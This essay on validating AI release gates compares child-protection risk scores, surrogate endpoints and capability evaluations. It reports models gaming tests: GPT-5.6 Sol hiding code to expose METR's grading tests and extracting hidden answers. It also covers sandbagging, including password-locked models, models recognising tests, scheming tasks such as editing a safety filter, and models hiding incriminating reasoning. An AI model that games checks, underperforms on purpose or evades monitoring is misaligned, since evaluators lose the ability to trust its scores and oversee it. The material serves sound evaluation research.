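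Both sides also need a record of what the developer did. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record how they helped students. If a high-risk student graduated, the department's data could not show whether the score was wrong or a teacher had stepped in. An AI developer can avoid this gap by logging when it turned each safeguard on, who had access to the model, which attempts it blocked and when a safeguard failed. Records of failures are especially useful because they show what attackers do with the model when nothing stops them.

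## Study designs that recover the missing outcomes

A developer's logs record what happened under the decision it made. To find out what a different decision would have led to, an evaluator needs similar cases that received different treatment for reasons unrelated to their danger. The most direct way to get them is to randomise the restriction. If a county investigated a random half of its high-scoring families and left the others alone, the outcomes of the second half would give a fair estimate of Y0 for both. But the county would be withholding help from children it believed to be in danger. Researchers have therefore randomised something safer, or looked for accidents and court rulings that had a similar effect.

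### Randomising who sees the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a large Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. Software scored each child's risk of removal from home from 1 to 20, and a random draw determined whether the team could see the score. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of cases when they could see it.

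Their January 2025 paper reports 29% fewer hospital admissions for injuries among children whose scores the teams could see. The other children averaged 0.21 admissions each, and the teams' access to the tool lowered that average by 0.06. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

These figures cover only the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year. Grimon and Mills excluded children who entered later because they had only a few months of hospital records, and because the county let its teams see every child's score when the trial ended, which blurred the difference between the groups. But they had not registered this restriction before the trial. Researchers register their plans in advance so that they can't choose, even unintentionally, the sample with the most impressive result. Grimon and Mills report that their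 main results also hold when they include all 4,681 children, but the 29% comes from the smaller sample.

The 29% measures the effect of giving teams the tool, which depends on how people use it as well as on how accurate the scores are. With access, teams investigated about the same share of families as without it, and no more of the high-scoring ones. Their notes suggest that they paid closer attention to the new allegation, which the score doesn't take into account. A mediocre score might have the same benefit if it prompted a better discussion. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, so a trial of access would reveal very little about whether those scores were right.

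The children whose scores stayed hidden are more useful for judging accuracy, because nobody could act on their scores and so change the outcomes being predicted. Among these children, Grimon and Mills found that higher scores went with more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. But teams still investigated about 30% of families on their own judgement, so the finding shows how well the score predicted outcomes under the county's old way of working, not how well it predicted Y0.

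A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had a different pattern of results. It randomised supervisors' access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Access increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The scores would therefore be self-fulfilling if an evaluator checked them against foster-care placements.

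An AI developer could randomly hide a score from its release committee, but it makes only a few release decisions a year. Even with thousands of children, Grimon and Mills could not tell whether access to risk scores reduced rarer outcomes, such as hospital visits that doctors coded as maltreatment. The design is better suited to staff who review thousands of user accounts. A developer could also calculate a new test's scores without showing them to anyone who decides on releases, then compare them with later outcomes. This would keep the new scores from affecting those outcomes, though restrictions imposed because of older tests would still affect them.

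### Comparing periods before and after adoption

Allegheny County switched its tool on for all screeners in August 2016, so evaluators had no randomly chosen comparison group. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes an evaluation based partly on interrupted time series, a method that checks whether a trend changes when a policy begins. The summary acknowledges that such methods are less robust than a randomised trial. Grimon and Mills read the evaluation as evidence that the tool reduced racial disparities, but they consider its results on children's welfare less clear.

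A later study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), examines those disparities in more detail, using 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, that screeners could investigate or dismiss. Before the tool was adopted, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child than one that involved only White children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%, after adoption. This comparison assumes that the gap would otherwise have followed its earlier trend. If the county had started another programme to reduce disparities at the same time, that programme's effect would be wrongly attributed to the tool.

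To estimate the tool's effect on the racial gap in removals from home, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared neglect reports with abuse reports. State law requires the county to investigate abuse reports, so the tool can't affect their screening. They used a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change in the gap among abuse reports from the change among neglect reports. The gap narrowed by 1.7 points more among neglect reports. That is 48% of the original gap, but the estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

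*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) studied the same tool over a shorter period and found no change in the gap. Screeners investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of the others before adoption, and 62% and 53% afterwards. The two teams used different years, different controls and slightly different definitions of the groups. For the riskiest reports, Fogliato and colleagues' estimate points in the same direction as the other team's, but it is too imprecise to settle the matter. The disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either result. In a draft of their paper, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) also disclosed that two of them had built the tool under contract to the county.

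Rittenhouse and colleagues also tried to measure mistakes, counting a dismissed report as a miss if the authorities removed a child from the home within the next six months. With the tool, misses fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children, which is evidence that screeners made better decisions. Like the trials of access, the study can't show what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation.

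An AI developer could use the same method to evaluate a safeguard. Suppose that misuse falls from 50 to 20 cases per 100,000 accounts on a product with a new filter, and from 50 to 40 on a product without it. The estimated effect of the filter is

(20 − 50) − (40 − 50) = −20

This would be an overestimate if some attackers had moved to the unfiltered product. If that product's figure would have fallen to 30 without them, the filter prevented only 10 cases per 100,000. The method is much weaker for a gate on whole models, because each new model differs from the last in many ways besides the gate, and severe harm is too rare to show a trend.

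### When the tool displayed the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny came closer to revealing the missing outcomes. Database queries sometimes returned zero for families that had records, so screeners saw the wrong scores. Fogliato and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 10,946 reports made after the tool's launch.

If these errors had occurred at random and screeners had believed them, some families with a correct score of 19 would have appeared as a 9. Screeners would have dismissed many of these families, and their later outcomes would have given a good estimate of Y0 for high-scoring families in general.

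The errors were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a family's records whether its score would be wrong, because a false zero matters only if there is something on record. Screeners investigated families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. They could still read the records and consider what the caller had said, and most of the wrong scores were only slightly off. Among families with the same correct score, those whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of being offered services or having an old case reopened, so they probably were riskier. Because the screeners judged well, the fault left few dangerous families uninvestigated, which protected children but gave evaluators few such cases to learn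 from.

The fault is better evidence on whether people follow a score blindly. In the first version of the study, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) reported that screeners followed the tool less often when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The 2022 version qualifies that result with some sign that screeners followed flags that appeared by mistake, but there were only 41 such reports.

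AI safeguards fail by accident too. If a fault turned off a filter for an arbitrary set of accounts, the developer could compare those accounts with ones that still had the filter. The comparison would be fair only if the fault was unrelated to how people were using the model. A jailbreak would not allow a fair comparison, because people who look for one are more likely to intend harm.

### Cases on either side of a threshold

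A regression discontinuity design compares families that score just below a cutoff with families that score just above it. The two groups may be almost identical, but only the second gets the intervention. Any sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff is probably an effect of the intervention, as long as risk rises smoothly with score and nobody can adjust a score to move a family across the cutoff.

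Juan Perdomo and colleagues applied this method to Wisconsin's graduation scores by comparing students near the cutoff for a "high risk" label. They concluded that the scores may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but couldn't rule out that the scores had no effect.

Fogliato and colleagues decided against using the method for Allegheny. The tool's inputs are mostly discrete facts, such as whether a parent has been in jail, so its predictions jump from one value to another. Two families on opposite sides of the cutoff may therefore differ in some important way, and screeners may be responding to that difference instead of the score.

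When it works, the design estimates unrestricted risk only at the threshold. Suppose a company scores its users from 0 to 100 and applies a strict filter to those who score 70 or more. If 2% of users scoring 69 misuse the model and 0.8% of those scoring 70 do, the filter prevents about 60% of misuse at that point, and the risk without it is about 2%. The company could then check whether it wants to intervene at a risk of 2%, but it would learn nothing reliable about users who score 95.

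Comparing models just above and just below a release threshold would require many models close to it, and there are hardly any. A committee that weighs other evidence could also have good reasons to treat two models with nearly the same score differently. And since a score depends on how hard testers try to draw out the ability, a developer could keep a model below the threshold by ending the testing early.

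### Patients released by a court ruling

In 1966, a court decision forced authorities to move a large group of people to less secure conditions, even though experts had judged them too dangerous to release. Evaluators of a strict gate lack such a group. New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners after his sentence ended. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the United States Supreme Court ruled that the state had denied him protections it gave to other patients. New York then transferred 967 people in similar positions to ordinary mental hospitals.

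Psychiatrists had considered these patients too dangerous for such hospitals, and the staff prepared for violence. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza studied what happened over the next four years. About 20% of the patients assaulted someone, in hospital or outside, and about 3% went back to a secure hospital. Among 121 patients who returned to the community, nine were convicted of a crime over an average of two and a half years, and only one of those crimes was violent.

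If the psychiatrists were predicting that each patient would be violent, their precision was about 20%. This figure is more credible than one based on patients whom doctors chose to transfer, because the ruling applied to patients whether they seemed dangerous or harmless. The figure for the 121 is weaker evidence, since hospitals decided whom to discharge and presumably chose those who seemed safest.

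Even the 20% isn't quite the risk without restrictions, because the patients moved to another hospital, where staff still supervised and treated them. Many were also middle-aged, and some of the predictions were years old. The psychiatrists' sensitivity can't be calculated from the study, because it didn't follow the people they had judged safe. Predictions with a precision of 20% can still be useful. They are a poor basis for locking someone up for years, but if one in five restricted AI models would otherwise have caused a catastrophe, the restrictions would be clearly justified.

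An AI developer can't arrange a release of this kind, but one could happen if thieves published a withheld model's weights or a competitor released a model of similar ability without safeguards. An evaluator who had recorded a forecast beforehand could then compare it with what followed. The comparison would cover only one or two models, whereas Steadman and Cocozza studied hundreds of patients.

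### Experiments an AI developer could run

A developer can still randomise decisions whose worst outcome is tolerable, and could start with the order in which people get access. Suppose a company has approved 300 security organisations for a model's advanced cyber functions but can only admit 100 every three months. If it draws lots for the order, the organisations still waiting are a fair comparison group for those already using the model. Comparing how many serious flaws each group finds and fixes would measure how much the model helps skilled people in their real work, without lengthening the average wait. To measure effects that build up over time, the company should keep each organisation in its assigned group. Grimon and Mills did this with families, keeping each in its original group if someone reported it again.

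The company could also give a randomly chosen half of its vetted users a filter that lets borderline requests through, and keep the strict filter for the rest. It could then see what follows from requests that the strict filter would have blocked. If 500 such requests get through and reviewers find that ten contributed to an unauthorised attack, the strict filter's precision on borderline requests is 2% for this group. This recovers missing outcomes for requests, though not for models. Requests that could lead to mass harm would stay blocked for everyone, so the experiment would provide no information on them.

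Such a trial would need to be large. With 1,000 users in each group, misuse rates of 1% and 2% would mean 10 and 20 cases, and a gap at least that wide would appear about 7% of the time even if strictness made no difference. The company would also have to search both groups for misuse equally hard, since monitoring the users with the lenient filter more closely would make their misuse rate look higher.

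The third option is to remove the safeguards inside a closed simulation. Evaluators build a copy of a company's network and let the model attack it many times, with and without safeguards. If the model takes over the network in 30 of 100 runs without safeguards and in 3 of 100 with them, the safeguards prevent 90% of successful attacks in that setting. This is the only design that lets evaluators observe Y0 directly for a dangerous model. The network has to be isolated, because a model that can break into it may also be able to escape from it. The result applies to the real world only if the copied defences resemble real ones and the people playing the attackers are about as skilled and persistent as real criminals.

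### Why dangerous releases can't be randomised

To fully validate a gate, a developer would have to release, without restrictions, a random half of the models that exceed the threshold. Suppose the developer believes that each such model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster within a year, and that it could release 20 of them. It should expect about one disaster, which under OpenAI's definition could mean thousands of deaths. There would also be a 36% chance of no disaster, and the developer would then have put people at risk without showing that the models were safe.

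Medical trials also expose people to risk, but the participants agree to it, doctors are unsure which treatment is better, and the organisers can stop the trial if patients start to die. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would not have agreed to the risk. A developer that trusts its gate believes that an unrestricted release is the worse option, so it doesn't share the doctors' uncertainty. Stopping early may be impossible, because a company can't recall published weights and an attack may succeed before anyone notices it.

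The case against a lottery is weaker for models that barely exceed the threshold. A developer already releases models that score slightly lower, so it could choose at random between two adequate sets of safeguards without adding much risk. But it would have so few models this close to the threshold that it would learn very little, and the results would not apply to models far above it.

Without that experiment, a developer can't observe how criminals would use its most dangerous models with no restrictions. Vetted security firms have different aims from criminals, and a simulation includes only the attackers its designers put into it. The developer still has to rely on police work and intelligence to estimate how many groups would try to attack. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate of unrestricted risk will be wrong by about as much, even if everything else is measured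 carefully.

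## Checking that the test measures the capability

Developers can't observe what criminals would do with an unrestricted model, but they can check the first link in the chain from score to harm, which is whether the score reflects the capability. That check has to come before any study of predictive validity. Psychologists who validate hiring tests use the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

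Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people tested. If ability correlates 0.50 with later job performance and the test's reliability is 0.49, the scores will correlate only 0.50 × √0.49 = 0.35 with performance. An employer who sees only the 0.35 can't tell whether ability matters less than expected or the test measures it badly.

The formula covers random error. AI evaluations also have errors that push scores in one direction, and more data won't remove those.

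### Ten attempts on one network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability with "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10.

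Suppose that a gate restricts any model that can complete this attack at least half the time. On the raw scores, the first checkpoint passes and the second does not. The table shows how much of that could be luck. (The last two rows are hypothetical.)

| Attempts completed | Exact 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
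| 60 of 100 | 49.7% to 69.7% |

If the true rate were 7%, three or more completions would occur in only about 2.5% of such tests, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were 65%. Both of AISI's intervals include 50%, so neither result shows whether the model is above or below the threshold. With ten attempts, the interval would exclude 50% only if the model completed the task 0, 1, 9 or 10 times.

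The two results also don't show that the newer checkpoint was better at this attack. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 50%, their results would still differ by three or more completions about 26% of the time. AISI's second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, is better evidence of improvement because the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one never did.

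A release gate therefore needs a rule for undecided cases. The developer should restrict both checkpoints if it has to show that a model is below 50%, but it can release both without restrictions if someone else has to show that the model is above 50%.

These intervals also cover only the chance variation between repeated attempts at one attack on one network. A thousand attempts at "The Last Ones" would estimate its success rate very precisely, but would provide little evidence about networks with different weaknesses, or about networks defended by people, since AISI's simulations have no human defenders.

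### When the scoring rule decides the result

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. "Length" means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). To estimate it, evaluators give a model many tasks of different lengths, fit a curve to its successes and failures, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

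In June 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one trial submission, Sol hid code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

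| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

A developer that restricted models with a horizon above 40 hours, about one working week, would release Sol under the first rule and restrict it under the other two, even though the model's behaviour would be the same in each case.

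Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because nobody knows whether it could have done those tasks properly. Counting it as success may credit Sol with programming it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts creates a problem like selective labels, because the model's behaviour determines which tasks have a usable result. It also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

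How to score an attempt in which the model breaks into the grading system depends partly on what the gate is for. Breaking in is poor evidence of ordinary programming skill but quite good evidence of hacking skill, so a cyber gate might reasonably count some of these attempts as successes. A developer should choose the scoring rule before seeing the results and, where possible, close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks.

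METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI shared.

### Tasks that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an older one. OpenAI also considers progress on such skills in its Preparedness Framework.

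OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. One hidden test, for example, fails correct solutions that do not contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description.

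The 59.4% applies to a difficult subset, but that is still about 82 of the 500 problems. If all of those were impossible, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. A release threshold of 90% might therefore never have flagged any model, however capable. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. All the models it checked, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so they had probably seen those problems in training. This contamination raises scores without a matching rise in ability.

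OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

If the tests for every broken task had rejected correct work, no model could have scored much above 70%. The best score had already reached 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of them probably had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted solutions can partly cancel out in the average score, which makes a benchmark look more reliable than it is.

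### How hard the testers tried

Even with sound tasks, two teams can get very different scores from the same model if they set it up differently. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it states how the testers drew out that ability. A scaffold can help a model keep track of a long task and recover from mistakes. Tools let it run code and see the results. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) can stop it from refusing or teach it what kind of answer the testers want.

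Results also depend on the limit that testers usually set on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes as it works. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthens the best models' time horizon on its cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, measured at 80% reliability. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the most difficult ones first. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

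AISI uses the lower limit when it tracks progress, to compare new models with old ones under the same conditions. For a release decision, however, the relevant budget is whatever an attacker could afford. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which criminals could easily pay.

More tokens do not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual and measured the average gain:

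| Test | Field | Upper end of usual budget | Enlarged budget | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Programming | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

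To find out whether a budget is large enough, an evaluator can check whether the score is still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

(score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

which is the gain to expect from ten times as many tokens if the current rate continues. A model that scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million is improving by 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 points per tenfold increase, so its score is only a lower bound. They treat anything under one point as a plateau. By that standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

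A plateau may reflect the test method as much as the model. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and did no fine-tuning. They also found that letting models answer Humanity's Last Exam questions repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they were not. Hackers often find out immediately whether an attack has worked, so a cyber test without feedback would make a model look less useful to them than it is. Someone trying to grow a pathogen might wait weeks to learn whether an attempt has worked.

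Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a developer that has shown its budget is adequate for one model would have to show it again for each new model.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model can score below its ability because the testers' elicitation was weak. It can also do so through its own behaviour, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that in some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after the testers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A deployment gate also ties high scores to restrictions.

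*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. After up to 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and misclassifying all three honest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, while guessing would have got two or three right.

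The training did restore the sandbagging models' full performance, which is more useful for a release decision, and a single correct answer from the same test was enough. Training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, which is why the second team struggled to tell the two groups apart. But evaluators don't need to know why a score was low to decide on release. If brief training raises any model's score, the higher score is the better guide to what an attacker might get out of that model.

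Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in password-locked models than in models that deliberately underperform without being trained to. Training on a different test did not restore performance, nor did training the models not to refuse. Both sandbagging models were versions of the same base model, so the result needs to be repeated on others.

Clinical psychologists have a method for catching patients who fake memory loss. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 right. A score of 15 or lower would happen by luck only about 1% of the time, so it suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to do badly. They tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. If the correct answers are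 spread evenly across the positions, a model that always picks the first option will score about 25, the same as a model that knows nothing.

Developers also look for sandbagging in the reasoning that models write down as they work. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had found none. For an earlier model, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. thezvi doubts that this will remain true, and OpenAI's results with Astra support that doubt. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

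### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is the ability to distinguish a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by asking 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Of these transcripts, 413 came from tests. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best.

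Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. The rate at which models mention being tested is a lower limit, because a model may notice without writing it down. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one test of its behaviour.

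A model's awareness that it is being tested is a serious problem for safety evaluations, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. This awareness distorts a capability evaluation only if the model acts on it, by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or by looking for a way to cheat. Models that try to game a test may do so badly. The trade outlet Forkast reports that in one sandbagging test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the cases where it tried to game it.

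### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

A failed test can't rule out an ability, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, and the possibility of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) makes a low score even weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Sandbagging casts much less doubt on a high score, which evaluators can check by reading the transcript to confirm that the attack worked without cheating or memorised answers.

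Imagine that 10% of models have a dangerous ability, and that a test gives a high score to 90% of those models and to 5% of the others. A high score then means a 67% chance that the model has the ability, and a low score means a 1.2% chance. Now let 30% of the dangerous models hide their ability successfully. The test gives a high score to only 0.7 × 90% = 63% of the dangerous models:

| | No model hides its ability | 30% of dangerous models hide it |
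|---|---|---|
| Chance of the ability after a high score | 67% | 58% |
| Chance of the ability after a low score | 1.2% | 4.1% |

The chance after a high score falls only slightly, but the chance after a low score more than triples. A developer with a 2% limit would release these low-scoring models in the first case and should not release them in the second, but it could not tell from the scores alone which case it was in.

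### Checks for a low score

Before a developer uses a low score to support release, it should be able to show that:

- it tested the same version of the model that it plans to release
- the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, under every reasonable rule for counting cheating
- reviewers examined the tasks that the model failed and found them sound
- the score had stopped rising at the largest budget, with a scaffold and tools at least as good as an attacker could obtain
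- brief training on correct answers from the same test did not lift the score above the threshold
- the transcripts contain no refusals or signs of sandbagging that could explain the result

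## Testing against later evaluations and trials with people

A score that passes these checks is a sound measure of what a model can do, but nobody can observe the harm it is meant to forecast. An evaluator can instead compare the score with a nearer outcome, such as the result of a later, more direct test of the same danger, or how well people do at a laboratory task with the model's help. Medical researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate endpoint, and they have learned to use it cautiously.

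### How a substitute endpoint can mislead

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so many doctors prescribed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then gave one of the drugs or a placebo to patients whose irregular beats the drugs were known to suppress. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Irregular beats did identify patients at risk, but suppressing them with these drugs made the patients more likely to die.

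A substitute can therefore predict the real outcome well and still mislead researchers about a treatment's effect. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition to prevent this. Once researchers know a patient's substitute outcome, knowing which treatment the patient had should not improve their forecast of the real outcome. Few substitutes meet this condition, so researchers also check across many trials whether treatments that change the substitute more also change the real outcome more. Blood pressure does well on this second check as a substitute for strokes.

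For an AI gate, the treatment is access to the model. Suppose a trial measures how much a model improves people's written plans for a laboratory procedure. Prentice's condition would require two people with equally good plans to have the same chance of success in the laboratory, whether or not a model had helped them. Someone who copied a plan from a model may understand it less well than someone who worked it out alone, in which case plan scores overstate the model's help. But a model can also answer questions when an experiment goes wrong, which plan scores don't measure.

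### Apollo's early warnings

A precursor evaluation is a substitute for a test of the dangerous ability itself. In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research checked whether its own precursor evaluations for scheming had worked. A model schemes when it pursues its own goals by deceiving the people in charge of it. Apollo built the evaluations in May 2024 and based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o on them. In December 2024 it published tests that measured scheming more directly.

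The precursor tests covered whether a model could reason about itself and keep track of what someone else knows, two abilities that Apollo thought a scheming model would need. In one self-reasoning task, a model has to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a safety filter is blocking the word, and edit the filter. In a task about what others know, a model might have to order supplies for a party at which parents will learn their baby's sex, without letting the user find out early. In the scheming tests, a model has a goal that turns out to conflict with what its developers or users want, and the evaluators check whether it resorts to deception or sabotage.

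Each task came in easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones. Apollo ran every evaluation 100 times on each of 22 models and recorded the success rates. It then paired each of ten thresholds on the precursor tests with each of ten on the scheming tests, giving 100 pairs for each level of difficulty. A model that exceeds the scheming threshold but not the precursor threshold counts as a miss, and the reverse counts as a false alarm.

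Some pairs had few misses, but often for a trivial reason, such as a scheming threshold of 0.85 that hardly any model could reach. Many of the more useful pairs had misses, though a good early warning would have none. Apollo considered the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

The precursor scores correlated at 0.816 with a public index of general capability, while the scheming scores correlated with it at only 0.412, which was not statistically significant. If general capability were the only thing the two sets of tests had in common, their scores would correlate at about 0.816 × 0.412 ≈ 0.34, and the precursors would account for about 11% of the variation in scheming scores. The index alone would account for 0.412², or 17%. Because the index is free, precursors are worth building only if they account for more than that. Apollo reports that its precursors accounted for little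 of the variation but does not compare them with the index.

The easy versions were somewhat useful as predictors, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. Many models scored zero on the hard versions of both sets, so those scores couldn't be used to rank them. The hard precursor tasks also tended to depend on a single unusual insight, such as checking whether something is altering the model's output. Even a very capable model may never check this without a hint, so a warning system built on such a task could fail to give a warning as models became able to scheme.

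Apollo describes the work as a research note on a small set of tests, less rigorous than a published paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions. Its scheming tests also mix what a model can do with what it tends to do. A model that could scheme but doesn't will score low on them, so even a perfect test of ability would look like a poor predictor. The result could be due to flaws in the precursors, the later tests or both. It is still a serious warning for developers who rely on precursors, since few have published a check of this kind. Apollo recommends testing the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

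### Repeating the check on other tests

Another evaluator could adapt Apollo's method as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, write down which later test the precursor should predict and how many misses would be too many.
2. Run both tests on the same models, including old ones, with the same tools and enough attempts to measure each success rate well.
3. Examine each test separately. Easier versions should have higher scores, and a version on which most models score zero or 100% should be set aside.
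4. Count misses and false alarms for every pair of thresholds, and publish the whole grid.
5. Find out whether a public index of general capability predicts the later test just as well.
6. Choose the thresholds using older models and try them on newer ones.

The last step matters because someone who searches 100 pairs will probably find one that looks good by luck. Apollo similarly says that its own predictions had the benefit of hindsight and would have been worse in real use.

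Small numbers of models limit even a careful check. Suppose six of 22 models exceed the later threshold and the precursor flagged four of them. Its miss rate is then two in six, or 33%. Even if it had flagged all six, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. The later test may also share a flaw with the precursor, such as tasks that look artificial to the model, in which case the two will agree even when both are wrong about what the model can do.

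### The biological safeguards of 2025

In biology, researchers can check a model's test scores against what people achieve with its help, which is a step closer to actual harm. This check matters because two companies restricted models based on written tests.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger protections against theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, and wrote that it might remove them if later testing showed they were unnecessary. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

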